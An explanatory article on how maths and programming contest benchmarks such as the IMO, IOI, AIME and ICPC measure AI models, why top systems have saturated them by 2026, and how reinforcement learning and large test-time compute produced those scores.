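# Why maths and programming contest benchmarks saturate, and what their scores are worth afterwards

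## What contest benchmarks measure and when they count as saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many of the best-known benchmarks in mathematics and programming come from contests for school and university students, mostly for practical reasons. Organisers write new problems every year, agree on how to mark them and publish the results of strong human entrants, so anyone with access to a model can give it the same problems and see where it would have ranked.

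Contest papers usually have a maximum score, and the best models have been reaching it. Once several models score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer shows which is better, and researchers call it saturated. How soon that happens depends partly on how the contest awards points and partly on how it was adapted to test models.

### How the contests award points

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading world contest for secondary-school students. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, it runs over two consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. Contestants write full proofs without books or calculators. Each problem earns a whole number of points up to 7, so a perfect paper scores 42. The team's leaders and the host's coordinators mark each solution separately, using a scheme that the jury of team leaders has approved, then meet to settle the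 score.

Medals depend on rank, so the score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the paper. Normally at most half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so gold goes to roughly the top twelfth. Full marks are much rarer, and only seven of the 666 contestants got them in 2026, according to GMA News.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent for programming. Contestants get three tasks and five hours on each of two days, and each task is worth 100 points. The 2026 contest rules divide a task into subtasks, each with its own hidden test cases. A program's score on a subtask is normally its score on the worst of those cases, so one failed case can reduce the subtask score to zero. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per task, sees the subtask scores after each, and keeps the best result on every subtask. In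 the rules' own example, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and a second earns 0 and 40. Each program totals 40 points, but the contestant gets 70.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a qualifying round for the US olympiad. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, each with 15 questions to be answered in three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a computer can grade the papers instantly, which largely explains their appeal to people who test models. However, a correct answer reached by a faulty argument earns full credit, which it would not at the IMO.

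At the World Finals of the ICPC, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three share one computer for five hours. Judges rank them by problems solved, then by total time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected attempt on a problem they eventually solve. The contest site AtCoder holds two finals. *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* had five tasks worth 900 to 2,500 points, and ties went to the faster and more accurate entrant. *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* had a single problem, and its final ranking used different inputs from the provisional one. Nobody expects a full mark in heuristic contests, which ask for a better solution where the best possible one is hard to find, as the organisers' account atcoder_official (2026) explained in *THIRD Programming Contest 2026(AtCoder Heuristic Contest 061) Announcement*.

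### From exam paper to benchmark

Each problem in a benchmark is an item, so an AIME paper has 15 items and an IMO paper has six. Contest organisers set all the other conditions for human contestants, including the time limit, the permitted tools and the graders. Whoever tests a model has to set these conditions again, so two scores on the same six problems can come from quite different tests.

Contest organisers sometimes set the conditions for AI entries and grade the solutions themselves. GMA News reported that technology firms at the 2026 IMO received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company that entered a model, said that the rules strictly forbade human intervention and that the firms submitted their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

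The olympiad in informatics had two kinds of AI entry a year earlier, according to committee minutes from the IOI (2025). Staff supervised the onsite entry and checked, for instance, that it had no internet access. Online entrants were trusted to follow the rules, and if they published a result they had to add that nobody had verified the absence of human help. Both kinds had the same time and submission limits as the students. OpenAI entered online, according to Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world's top programming competitions* (2025), so there is only the company's word that it had no human help. The committee discussed another AI contest the following February, and the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) record that the president wanted a more proper and formal one.

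Whether an AI's contest result is "official" can be disputed. After the 2025 IMO, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the company's results. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a grader at that olympiad, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the official personnel endorse. The grader also asked for an arbiter outside the companies to set the test conditions and for those conditions to be public. The dispute leaves open who chose the conditions, which matters when comparing one company's score with another's, though it doesn't suggest that the marks were wrong.

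Outsiders can also run models on the problems once they are public. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 IMO problems to four AI systems and reported 42 out of 42 for each, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). IMO answers are proofs, so the reliability of these scores depends on who graded them.

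Programming contests are easier to grade for outsiders, who can use the official test cases. *IOI*, a benchmark from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, uses 18 tasks from three years of the olympiad. The model works in a sealed environment with a C++ compiler, the problem statement and the sample data, without access to the public internet or the official tests. It also cannot submit programs for a score along the way, and only its final program counts. In this respect the benchmark is harsher than the olympiad, where a student has 50 scored submissions. An earlier version gave models a grading tool, and the company keeps the two sets of results separate because they are not comparable.

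Testing a model after a contest has ended risks contamination, which live entries mostly avoid. Contamination means that the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so its score may reflect memory as much as problem-solving. The IMO's regulations call for new problems that no other competition has used, but the problems are no longer new once their solutions reach the web. Vals AI uses tasks from several years partly to check for contamination. The 2026 tasks came out only after the listed models were trained, so a model that had merely memorised the older tasks should do visibly worse on the new ones.

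### How many attempts count

Language models are partly random, and the same model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of items that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on an item is p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

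An item that a model solves half the time thus has a 94% chance of falling at least once in four tries.

The two measures can differ widely. The research group Epoch AI compared models on 2025 contest problems, sorted by difficulty. On the hardest AIME questions, the last two of each paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69%, but it solved every one at least once in four attempts. Epoch AI interpreted the shortfall as a lack of reliability rather than ability. That seems right for those questions, though there were only four of them.

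Repeated failure is harder to interpret. Epoch AI also gave Google's public Deep Think model ten tries at each of two harder problems from the 2024 IMO, and it solved neither. A model with a 10% chance per try would still fail all ten tries at a problem about a third of the time, so the result shows little more than that the model can't solve those problems reliably.

Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability, because somebody who knows the answer has to pick out the successful attempt. Companies entering a contest often use a different method, best-of-n, in which the system writes several solutions, grades them itself and submits the one it rates highest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likened this to several students working separately and then choosing the best paper to submit, and argued that human scores would probably rise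 too under such a rule. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the system still has to recognise its own best solution without help. The IOI is somewhere in between, because its students get many attempts and the grader tells them which ones worked.

### How much of a score is chance

A model that solves 80% of one paper would probably not solve exactly 80% of another, equally hard one. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that solves a share p of n items it is

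√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 12 of the 15 questions right on an AIME paper, p is 0.8 and the formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/15), or about 0.10. That is ten percentage points, roughly a question and a half. A second model that gets 14 right has a standard error of about six points. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is about 12 points, while the gap is about 13. Statisticians commonly want a gap of about twice its standard error (1.96 times, for 95% confidence) before they treat it as more than luck, so a lead of two questions on one AIME paper is weak evidence that the second model is better.

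Adding items reduces the standard error slowly. Using both of a year's papers doubles n but cuts the first model's standard error only from ten points to seven. The formula assumes that items are independent and that each is either right or wrong, so it is a rough guide for contests with partial credit.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

A benchmark's discriminative power is its ability to show which of two models is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of that power among the top models when their scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice. The ceiling may be below 100%, because errors in the answer key cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If the top models' scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated,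 and better models may still get different scores on it.

To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues compare the top-ranked model with the fifth and count them as alike when the gap between their scores is at most 1.96 times its standard error. They calculate that error with the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, and this makes their margin wider than the usual formula would. For the ceiling they take the highest score any model has reached, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, even if it scores 30%. They acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice. Someone still has to check whether the unsolved items are solvable.

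The Vals AI benchmark shows that saturation, under this definition, depends on which models are compared and when. On 19 November 2026 two models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tied at 100%, and the fifth model had 91%. With 18 tasks, the plain formula gives a standard error of about seven points for that nine-point gap. The top five are therefore statistically indistinguishable and near the maximum, so the benchmark is saturated for them. The fifteenth model had 68%, nearly three standard errors behind the leaders, so the same tasks still separate models at those two levels.

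Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of the definition because good human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they pass people. If the best human scores 70% on a 400-item benchmark and two models score 80% and 90%, both models have beaten every human, and the gap between them is still four times its standard error. At the IMO, a gold medal takes less than the maximum of 42 points, but a few students reach that maximum in most years, so a model can at most tie with them.

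At the 2025 IMO, systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so they tied without reaching full marks. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result tells us little about progress in AI's abilities, because of bad luck with the problems. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. This gap could also explain the tie, since an exam with no problems of intermediate difficulty could hardly have separated the two systems, whichever was stronger. Two systems and six problems are too few to establish stagnation statistically, but a longer benchmark with the same gap in difficulty would have the same limitation.

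## How AI scores reached the top of the contests

In July 2026, a year after that tie, AI systems solved all six IMO problems for the first time. An AI system had already solved every problem at one of the main university programming finals, and in August another outscored every student at the olympiad in informatics. The table lists the main results since 2024 from contests with human entrants to compare against.

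| Year | Contest | System | AI result | Best human result | Did the organisers grade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28/42 | 42 | No |
| 2024 | IOI | Specialised system (OpenAI) | 49th percentile | About half the students ranked higher | Unclear |
| 2025 | IMO | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35/42 | 42 | Yes, though one IMO grader disputed the word "official" |
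| 2025 | IMO | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35/42 | 42 | No, three former medallists did |
| 2025 | IOI | General-purpose models (OpenAI) | 6th place | Five students ranked higher | Online track, without supervision |
| 2025 | ICPC World Finals | GPT-5 and an experimental model (OpenAI) | 12/12 | 11 | Yes |
| 2025 | ICPC World Finals | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 10/12 | 11 | Ran under the organisers' guidance |
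| 2026 | AtCoder algorithm final | OpenAI system | 5/5 (8,300 points) | 4,300 points | Exhibition match at the event |
| 2026 | IMO | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42/42 | 42 | Yes, by RedNote's account |
| 2026 | IMO | Celia (Huawei) | 42/42 | 42 | Probably |
| 2026 | IMO | Four systems tested by Deedy Das | 42/42 each | 42 | No |
| 2026 | IOI | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (Nvidia) | 535.4/600 | 498.27 | No, the run was unsupervised |

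### School problems and the AIME

Before AI companies turned to the olympiads, researchers mostly tested models on large collections of school problems. Two collections from 2021 became standard, and Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes how quickly models saturated them. GSM8K, from OpenAI, has 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student can solve in two to eight steps. One problem asks for the total capacity of three classes, where one has room for 120 pupils and the other two each have room for an eighth as many. The answer is 150. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023.

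MATH, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. One asks for which values of p the inequality

3(pq² + p²q + 3q² + 3pq)/(p + q) > 2p²q

holds for every positive q. The expression in the first bracket factors into q(p + q)(p + 3). Cancelling p + q, and then q, leaves 2p² − 3p − 9 < 0, which is true for p between −1.5 and 3. But a negative p won't do, because the fraction is undefined when q equals −p, so the answer is 0 ≤ p < 3. The best models solved about 5% of such problems when MATH came out, against about 40% for a computer science PhD student. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024.

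The AIME has harder questions but still asks only for a final answer, and it has also saturated. In June 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on that year's papers and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 99.17%. The gap of 0.83 points equals one wrong answer in four passes through the year's 30 questions.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. The comparison with student medallists was generous, because people first translated each problem by hand into formal mathematical language and the systems could exceed the students' limit of nine hours for all six problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which joins a language model to a geometry engine, solved one translated problem within 19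 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days to solve three others.

In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did without both allowances. They read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the time limit and scored 35 points each. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, and the graders found its solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade each of its proofs independently (Himalaya Times, 2025). Dolinar also cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

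Both systems were experimental, and models already on sale did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that uses newly released contest papers to avoid contamination, tested about 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. The best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants overall, but they scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO, or fewer than 17 of the 42 points. Five of the 641 students got full marks that year.

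The Chinese companies Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) and Huawei announced the first full scores at the IMO in July 2026. RedNote said in GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process. Huawei's system, Celia, presumably went through the same process, though the company's reported statement mentions only the result. Chen (2026) noted in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family of three. The IMO can't show whether the two larger models are stronger, because they could at best have tied with the smallest.

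Deedy Das himself tested four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI (Kimi K3). These scores are unofficial, and lenient grading may have added a point to some of them. Even so, including the results that RedNote and Huawei announced, systems from six developers had a reported score of 42, a year after the best two systems had each missed a whole problem.

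The 2026 paper was still hard for people. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* shows a US contestant in ninth place with 39 points, so only eight of the 666 students scored higher. The US team came second overall, yet four of its six members got 4 points or fewer on the third problem. Some AI models also found the paper hard. For *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline ran several cheaper models and gave GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, 21 points. Qwen 3.6 35B, a much smaller model, got 16, the same as the median student. The paper is therefore still useful for ranking models at that level, though not the leading ones.

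### The USA olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which the AIME is a qualifying round, also has six proof problems worth 7 points each. It is a useful check on the IMO results because the MathArena team has tested models on it in both years and sells none of them.

In spring 2025, even the best models scored below 25% on that year's exam. They were already good at contests that ask only for a final answer, so the low scores were mainly due to the difficulty of writing a complete and correct proof. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 exam, or about 41 of 42 points, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a later paper on the MathArena project.

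The two papers had different problems, so some of the rise could come from an easier year, but the difference in difficulty would have to be enormous to explain a rise of more than 70 percentage points. The IMO scores of publicly available models also rose in much the same way over the same period.

### The olympiad in informatics

OpenAI's first system to enter the IOI, in 2024, placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, although the company had built it for the contest, with a heavily fine-tuned model, synthetic test cases and features added by hand. In 2025 OpenAI used general-purpose models instead, with another model and a simple rule to choose among their programs. This system finished behind only five of the 330 students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The strongest of the general-purpose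 models had just scored 35 at the IMO, and OpenAI had not modified it for programming.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that within another year the model alone might outperform any such arrangement around it. But the record score of 2026 came from Nvidia, the chipmaker, which trained a model specially for programming contests and surrounded it with an elaborate procedure for generating, testing and correcting programs.

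*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia ran the system during the IOI itself, before the tasks became public. The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the students, no internet access and 50 submissions per task, at most one a minute. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, and the gold-medal cutoff was 361.12. The best of the nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so Nvidia's own account is the only evidence for the conditions.

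The training set began with 22,000 problems from online programming platforms and 16 families of contests over the past two decades. For each contest problem, an automated process collected the statement, time and memory limits, reference solutions and any available official tests. The team discarded problems on which a known correct solution failed or the tests gave inconsistent verdicts. It also left out the 2025 IOI tasks to use as a practice exam.

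Another AI model then wrote worked solutions to the problems, and the team fine-tuned its own model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the 477,642 solutions used for a first, general version. For the contest, the team switched to GLM-5.2, which wrote shorter answers and scored higher on the practice exam (66.0% against 55.3% with a single program per task). The switch raised the single-program score of Nvidia's model from 50.7% to 59.4%. This was still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%, so the fine-tuned model alone can't explain the result.

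Much of the rest came from the procedure used during the contest, which the team calls GenCorrect. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs for a task. The system submitted ten that behaved differently and received their scores on each subtask. It gave the model these scores and some of the earlier programs as a starting point for the next round. In the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, along with code to generate test inputs and a script to score the results. The system then submitted the ten programs that ranked highest. In total, the model wrote as many as 1,800 programs for a single task.

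To write so many programs in five hours, the team stored the model's numbers at lower precision. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but reduced its single-program score on the practice exam from 59.4% to 52.8%. The run was allocated up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Ficek and colleagues accept that the model and the students did not have equal resources, as each student had one computer.

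A single live run could have been lucky, so after the contest the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect, without the enlarged final round, five times on the same tasks. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. The mean was 23 points above Xu's score, while the lowest run would have lost to him by about three points, so the system would probably win most but not all such contests. The live score was only about 14 points above the mean and well inside the range, so it is hard to say whether the special preparations for the contest helped.

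The lead over the best human also depends on that year's tasks. The gold threshold was 438.3 in 2025, 77 points higher than in 2026, which suggests that students found the 2026 tasks harder. An AI system's lead grows in such a year if the tasks that are harder for students aren't also harder for the system.

Nvidia believes its system is the first to outscore the best student at any IOI. No other entrant appears to have published a score for the 2026 contest. Many people expected OpenAI to try, but it has not announced a result.

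### Full marks at the ICPC, the Putnam and AtCoder

OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where the best human team solved 11. An official ICPC judge evaluated their programs alongside the students', according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one on the ninth submission. The eight rejected submissions would not have changed OpenAI's ranking, since nobody else had solved all 12 problems.

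Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved. According to Google's account, quoted by Willison, it worked online under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access. Ten problems were enough for a gold medal, so reporting only the medals would have hidden the two-problem gap between the companies.

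An AI system achieved a similar result on the Putnam, a demanding mathematics exam for undergraduates in North America. In December 2025, an official proctor gave Axiom the problems as each part of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its system, AxiomProver, solved all 12, eight within the exam time and the other four after it. AxiomProver wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so their correctness depends much less on a human grader's judgement.

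The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final was harder for the AI. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a system in an exhibition match against the human finalists. Two of the five problems were unusually hard even for AtCoder, according to Psyho, a competitive programmer whose commentary appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. In earlier contests the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. This time, after two hours and several attempts, it had solved neither of the hard problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later, and finished with 8,300 points. The runner-up, listed as tour1st, had 4,300, and no human solved more than three problems.

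Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let the model use more computing power during the contest. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Psyho noted that earlier systems had either found a solution quickly or got nowhere, whereas this one made progress over hours.

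### At the ceiling or above human level

Nvidia's system beat every human at the IOI with 535.4 points, but that was 64.6 short of the maximum, so a stronger system could have scored higher. At the 2026 IMO, other systems had already scored the maximum of 42, so a stronger one could only have matched them. The IMO is saturated for the leading systems in the sense defined earlier, and so is the AIME. The USA olympiad is very close to saturated, with about one point left to gain on the 2026 paper.

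It is less clear whether the ICPC and AtCoder finals are saturated. An OpenAI system got full marks at each, but Google's system solved only 10 of the 12 ICPC problems in 2025, so that contest could still separate two strong systems. The AtCoder match had only one AI entrant. A system with full marks has no problems left to solve, but whether the contest can still rank other systems depends on how many of them also have full marks.

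## Why contest problems yield to training and computing time

Systems from six developers all reportedly scored 42 at the IMO in the same year, probably more because of the nature of the problems and the methods the developers share than because of any one company's discovery. Alexander Wei, a research scientist at OpenAI, credited his company's 2025 result to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" in a post that Willison reproduced. Contest problems suit both reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, and test-time compute, which is the computing spent while a model works on a problem rather than during its training.

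### Short problems of limited difficulty

A contest problem comes with everything needed to solve it, and a student has to be able to finish it in one sitting. Wei told Scientific American that an AIME problem takes around 10 minutes and an IMO problem 90. A model can write out a whole attempt at a problem this short in one go, and each attempt takes little computing time, so a developer can have it try the same problem hundreds of times.

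The exam also limits how hard a problem can be. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, by the US team's coach Evan Chen (2025), rates olympiad problems from 0 to 60 in steps of five. Chen considers 50 the highest rating still usable in an important timed exam, and gives 60 to problems that a high-school student could not solve in four and a half hours. Problems are mostly rated above 50 because their solutions take too long to work out, which is much less of an obstacle for a machine. By Chen's ratings, which he stresses are only his opinion, just three IMO problems from 2000 to 2025 reached 50 and none went higher, so a model that can solve problems at that level is unlikely to meet anything harder on the next paper.

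Developers can train models on decades of past contest papers. DeepScaleR, the training collection used in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), has about 40,000 problems from old olympiads and other contests, each with its final answer. New contest problems are supposed to be original, but they draw on a fairly stable stock of theorems and tricks. Chen cites the olympiad trainer Arthur Engel, who observed that a problem that seems hopeless to students can become easy once they have practised on a similar one. Students prepare on old papers too, so training a model on them is different from contamination.

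### Training by reward

The usual training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *ReSyn* (2026) describes how it works. The training software gives the model a question, and the model writes several solutions. A verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether a solution is correct, gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. It then repeats the process with another question.

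The verifier can be very simple when a problem has a final answer. In the DeepScaleR training, the model had to put its answer in a box, and a program extracted it and compared it with the answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such checks brittle, because a model can solve a problem and still lose the reward by writing the answer in another form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Developers therefore add algebra software that recognises equal expressions. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the model's program on test cases.

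A common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution's reward with the average for the model's attempts at the same problem. If the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct, the average reward is 4/16, or 0.25. Each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the adjustment pushes the model towards each correct solution and, more gently, away from each wrong one. (The standard formula also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

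The method therefore works on problems that the model solves only some of the time. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia prepared a model for the 2026 IMO. The team kept only the 9,597 training problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. A contest archive is a good source of such problems because it ranges from the first question of an easy paper to the last question of the IMO. As the model improves, its developers can move on to harder problems.

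Training usually includes a brake as well. In the form given by *DéjàQ* (2026), the software tries to maximise the average value of

r − βD

where r is the reward, D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. Without the second term, a model could earn rewards while its output became odd in other ways.

Developers also train models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Because people disagree and make mistakes, much of that work goes into estimating what they prefer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), automatic checking mostly removes this problem, but correct solutions to hard problems may still be very rare. The model has to find a correct solution by chance before it can learn from one.

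An automatic check of the final answer also gives full reward to a solution with the right answer and a bad argument, as the AIME would. This may partly explain why models did so badly on the proofs of the 2025 USA olympiad, where the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. To train models on proofs, developers need a verifier that can assess an argument, and in practice they use another language model. This extends the method to the IMO, but the reward then depends on how reliably that model grades proofs.

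### Many attempts at one problem

After training, developers can still raise a model's benchmark score by using more computing time on each problem. A typical system has the model write many solutions, scores them with a verifier, returns the best ones to the model with criticisms, and repeats this until a solution passes or time runs out. It then submits the highest-scoring solution.

The pass@k formula shows why repeated attempts are so effective. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries therefore has a 63% chance of at least one correct solution in 100 attempts, and over 99% in 500. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts, which is about 300 when p is 1% and about 3,000 when p is 0.1%. A company with a few hundred processors can run that many attempts, but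 a student cannot make them by hand.

A person or program still has to find the correct solution among the wrong ones. If p = 1%, 300 attempts give about three correct solutions and 297 wrong ones. A verifier that passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones lets through about 15 wrong solutions along with the three correct ones, so a solution picked at random from those that pass has a one-in-six chance of being right. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many of each and leave the chance at one in six, so past a certain point only a better verifier helps.

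If p is zero, 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero for every k, so more attempts don't help. Using a model's average score as p is a mistake. A model that always solves half the problems on a paper and never solves the rest averages 50%, and the formula would predict 94% after four attempts. Its actual score would still be 50%, because the extra attempts go to problems it has already solved or can't solve.

The sixth problem of the 2025 IMO is an example of a problem with p close to zero. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious guess is 4,048, but the answer is 2,112. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) explains why a computer search is also of limited help. Trying every arrangement is already infeasible on a 16 × 16 grid, so a program can solve only a few small cases from which to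 guess the pattern, and the solver must still prove that no smaller number works. Epoch AI noted that no language model had found even the right number.

When p is small but not zero, more computing can make up for much training. Google's public model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO in the MathArena tests, even though the testers had it write 32 solutions at a time and pick the winner in a knockout tournament it judged itself. Epoch AI reported that a UCLA professor got a gold-medal result from the same model with a more elaborate procedure and no further training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a small model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. It solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO by writing, checking and revising its own proofs, though the solutions were public by then.

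The same approach works in programming. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2026) found that scores on IOI tasks rose as the pool of candidate programs grew from 50 to 5,000 per subtask. Nvidia's record run at the 2026 olympiad also relied on large pools.

### Nvidia's system at the 2026 IMO

Most companies disclose little about how much computing went into an olympiad score, but Nvidia published its 2026 IMO system and the costs. The system entered the contest officially, and IMO graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. It worked entirely in ordinary mathematical prose, without internet access or a program for checking formal proofs.

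The work used three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia had released the first for general use. It trained the second on worked examples and the third by reinforcement learning on the 9,597 problems mentioned above. Roughly 70% of the 414,890 worked examples were judgements of proofs or assessments of such judgements.

In the first round, the system wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Each of the model's three versions made 16 attempts with each of eight sets of instructions, which suggested different strategies, such as looking for a counterexample. The two specially trained versions then judged each proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it got the top score all 16 times. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, attached up to eight criticisms to each and had the models write 192 revised proofs. It did this for up to eight rounds. At the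 end, all three versions marked the finalists from 0 to 7, with 48 marks per proof, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

The table shows how much computation each problem took. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that a language model processes and generates. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one Nvidia GB200 processor.

| Problem | Official points | Round that produced the submitted proof | Tokens up to that proof | GPU-hours up to that proof | GPU-hours in total |
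|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 707 million | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The second problem took about 40 times as many tokens as the first, although both earned 7 points. The total of 2.31 billion tokens and 4,785 GPU-hours equals running more than 500 GPUs through both exam sessions. Much of this computing did not improve the results. The four fully correct proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the other two submissions within 100 minutes. The system kept searching for better proofs of the third and sixth problems until each four-and-a-half-hour session ended, but found none.

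Nvidia then let the search continue. After nearly eight and a half hours, in the eighth round, the system produced a better solution to the sixth problem, using a further 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours. A panel of mathematicians without access to the official marking scheme gave it 4 points out of 7, which would have raised the total to 33. The system's solution to the third problem did not improve.

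At the contest deadline, the system's own verifiers scored it at roughly 32 points, two more than the graders awarded. The whole difference came from the third and sixth problems, where the verifiers gave more credit for incomplete work. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 marked the proofs afterwards and also gave about 32. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that language models share a blind spot here, in which case adding more models as judges won't necessarily correct the error. Still, two points out of 42 is a small error, and the system had not formally accepted either of the two incomplete proofs.

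On a test set of 300 proofs, the strict acceptance rule let through only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Nvidia accepted this trade because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool and can come back in the next round, whereas wrongly accepting one ends the search on that problem. Requiring 14 favourable judgements out of 16 would have recovered more correct proofs but let through 17% of the incorrect ones. The test set contained unusually many difficult, plausible-looking proofs, so an ordinary batch of wrong proofs should be easier to filter.

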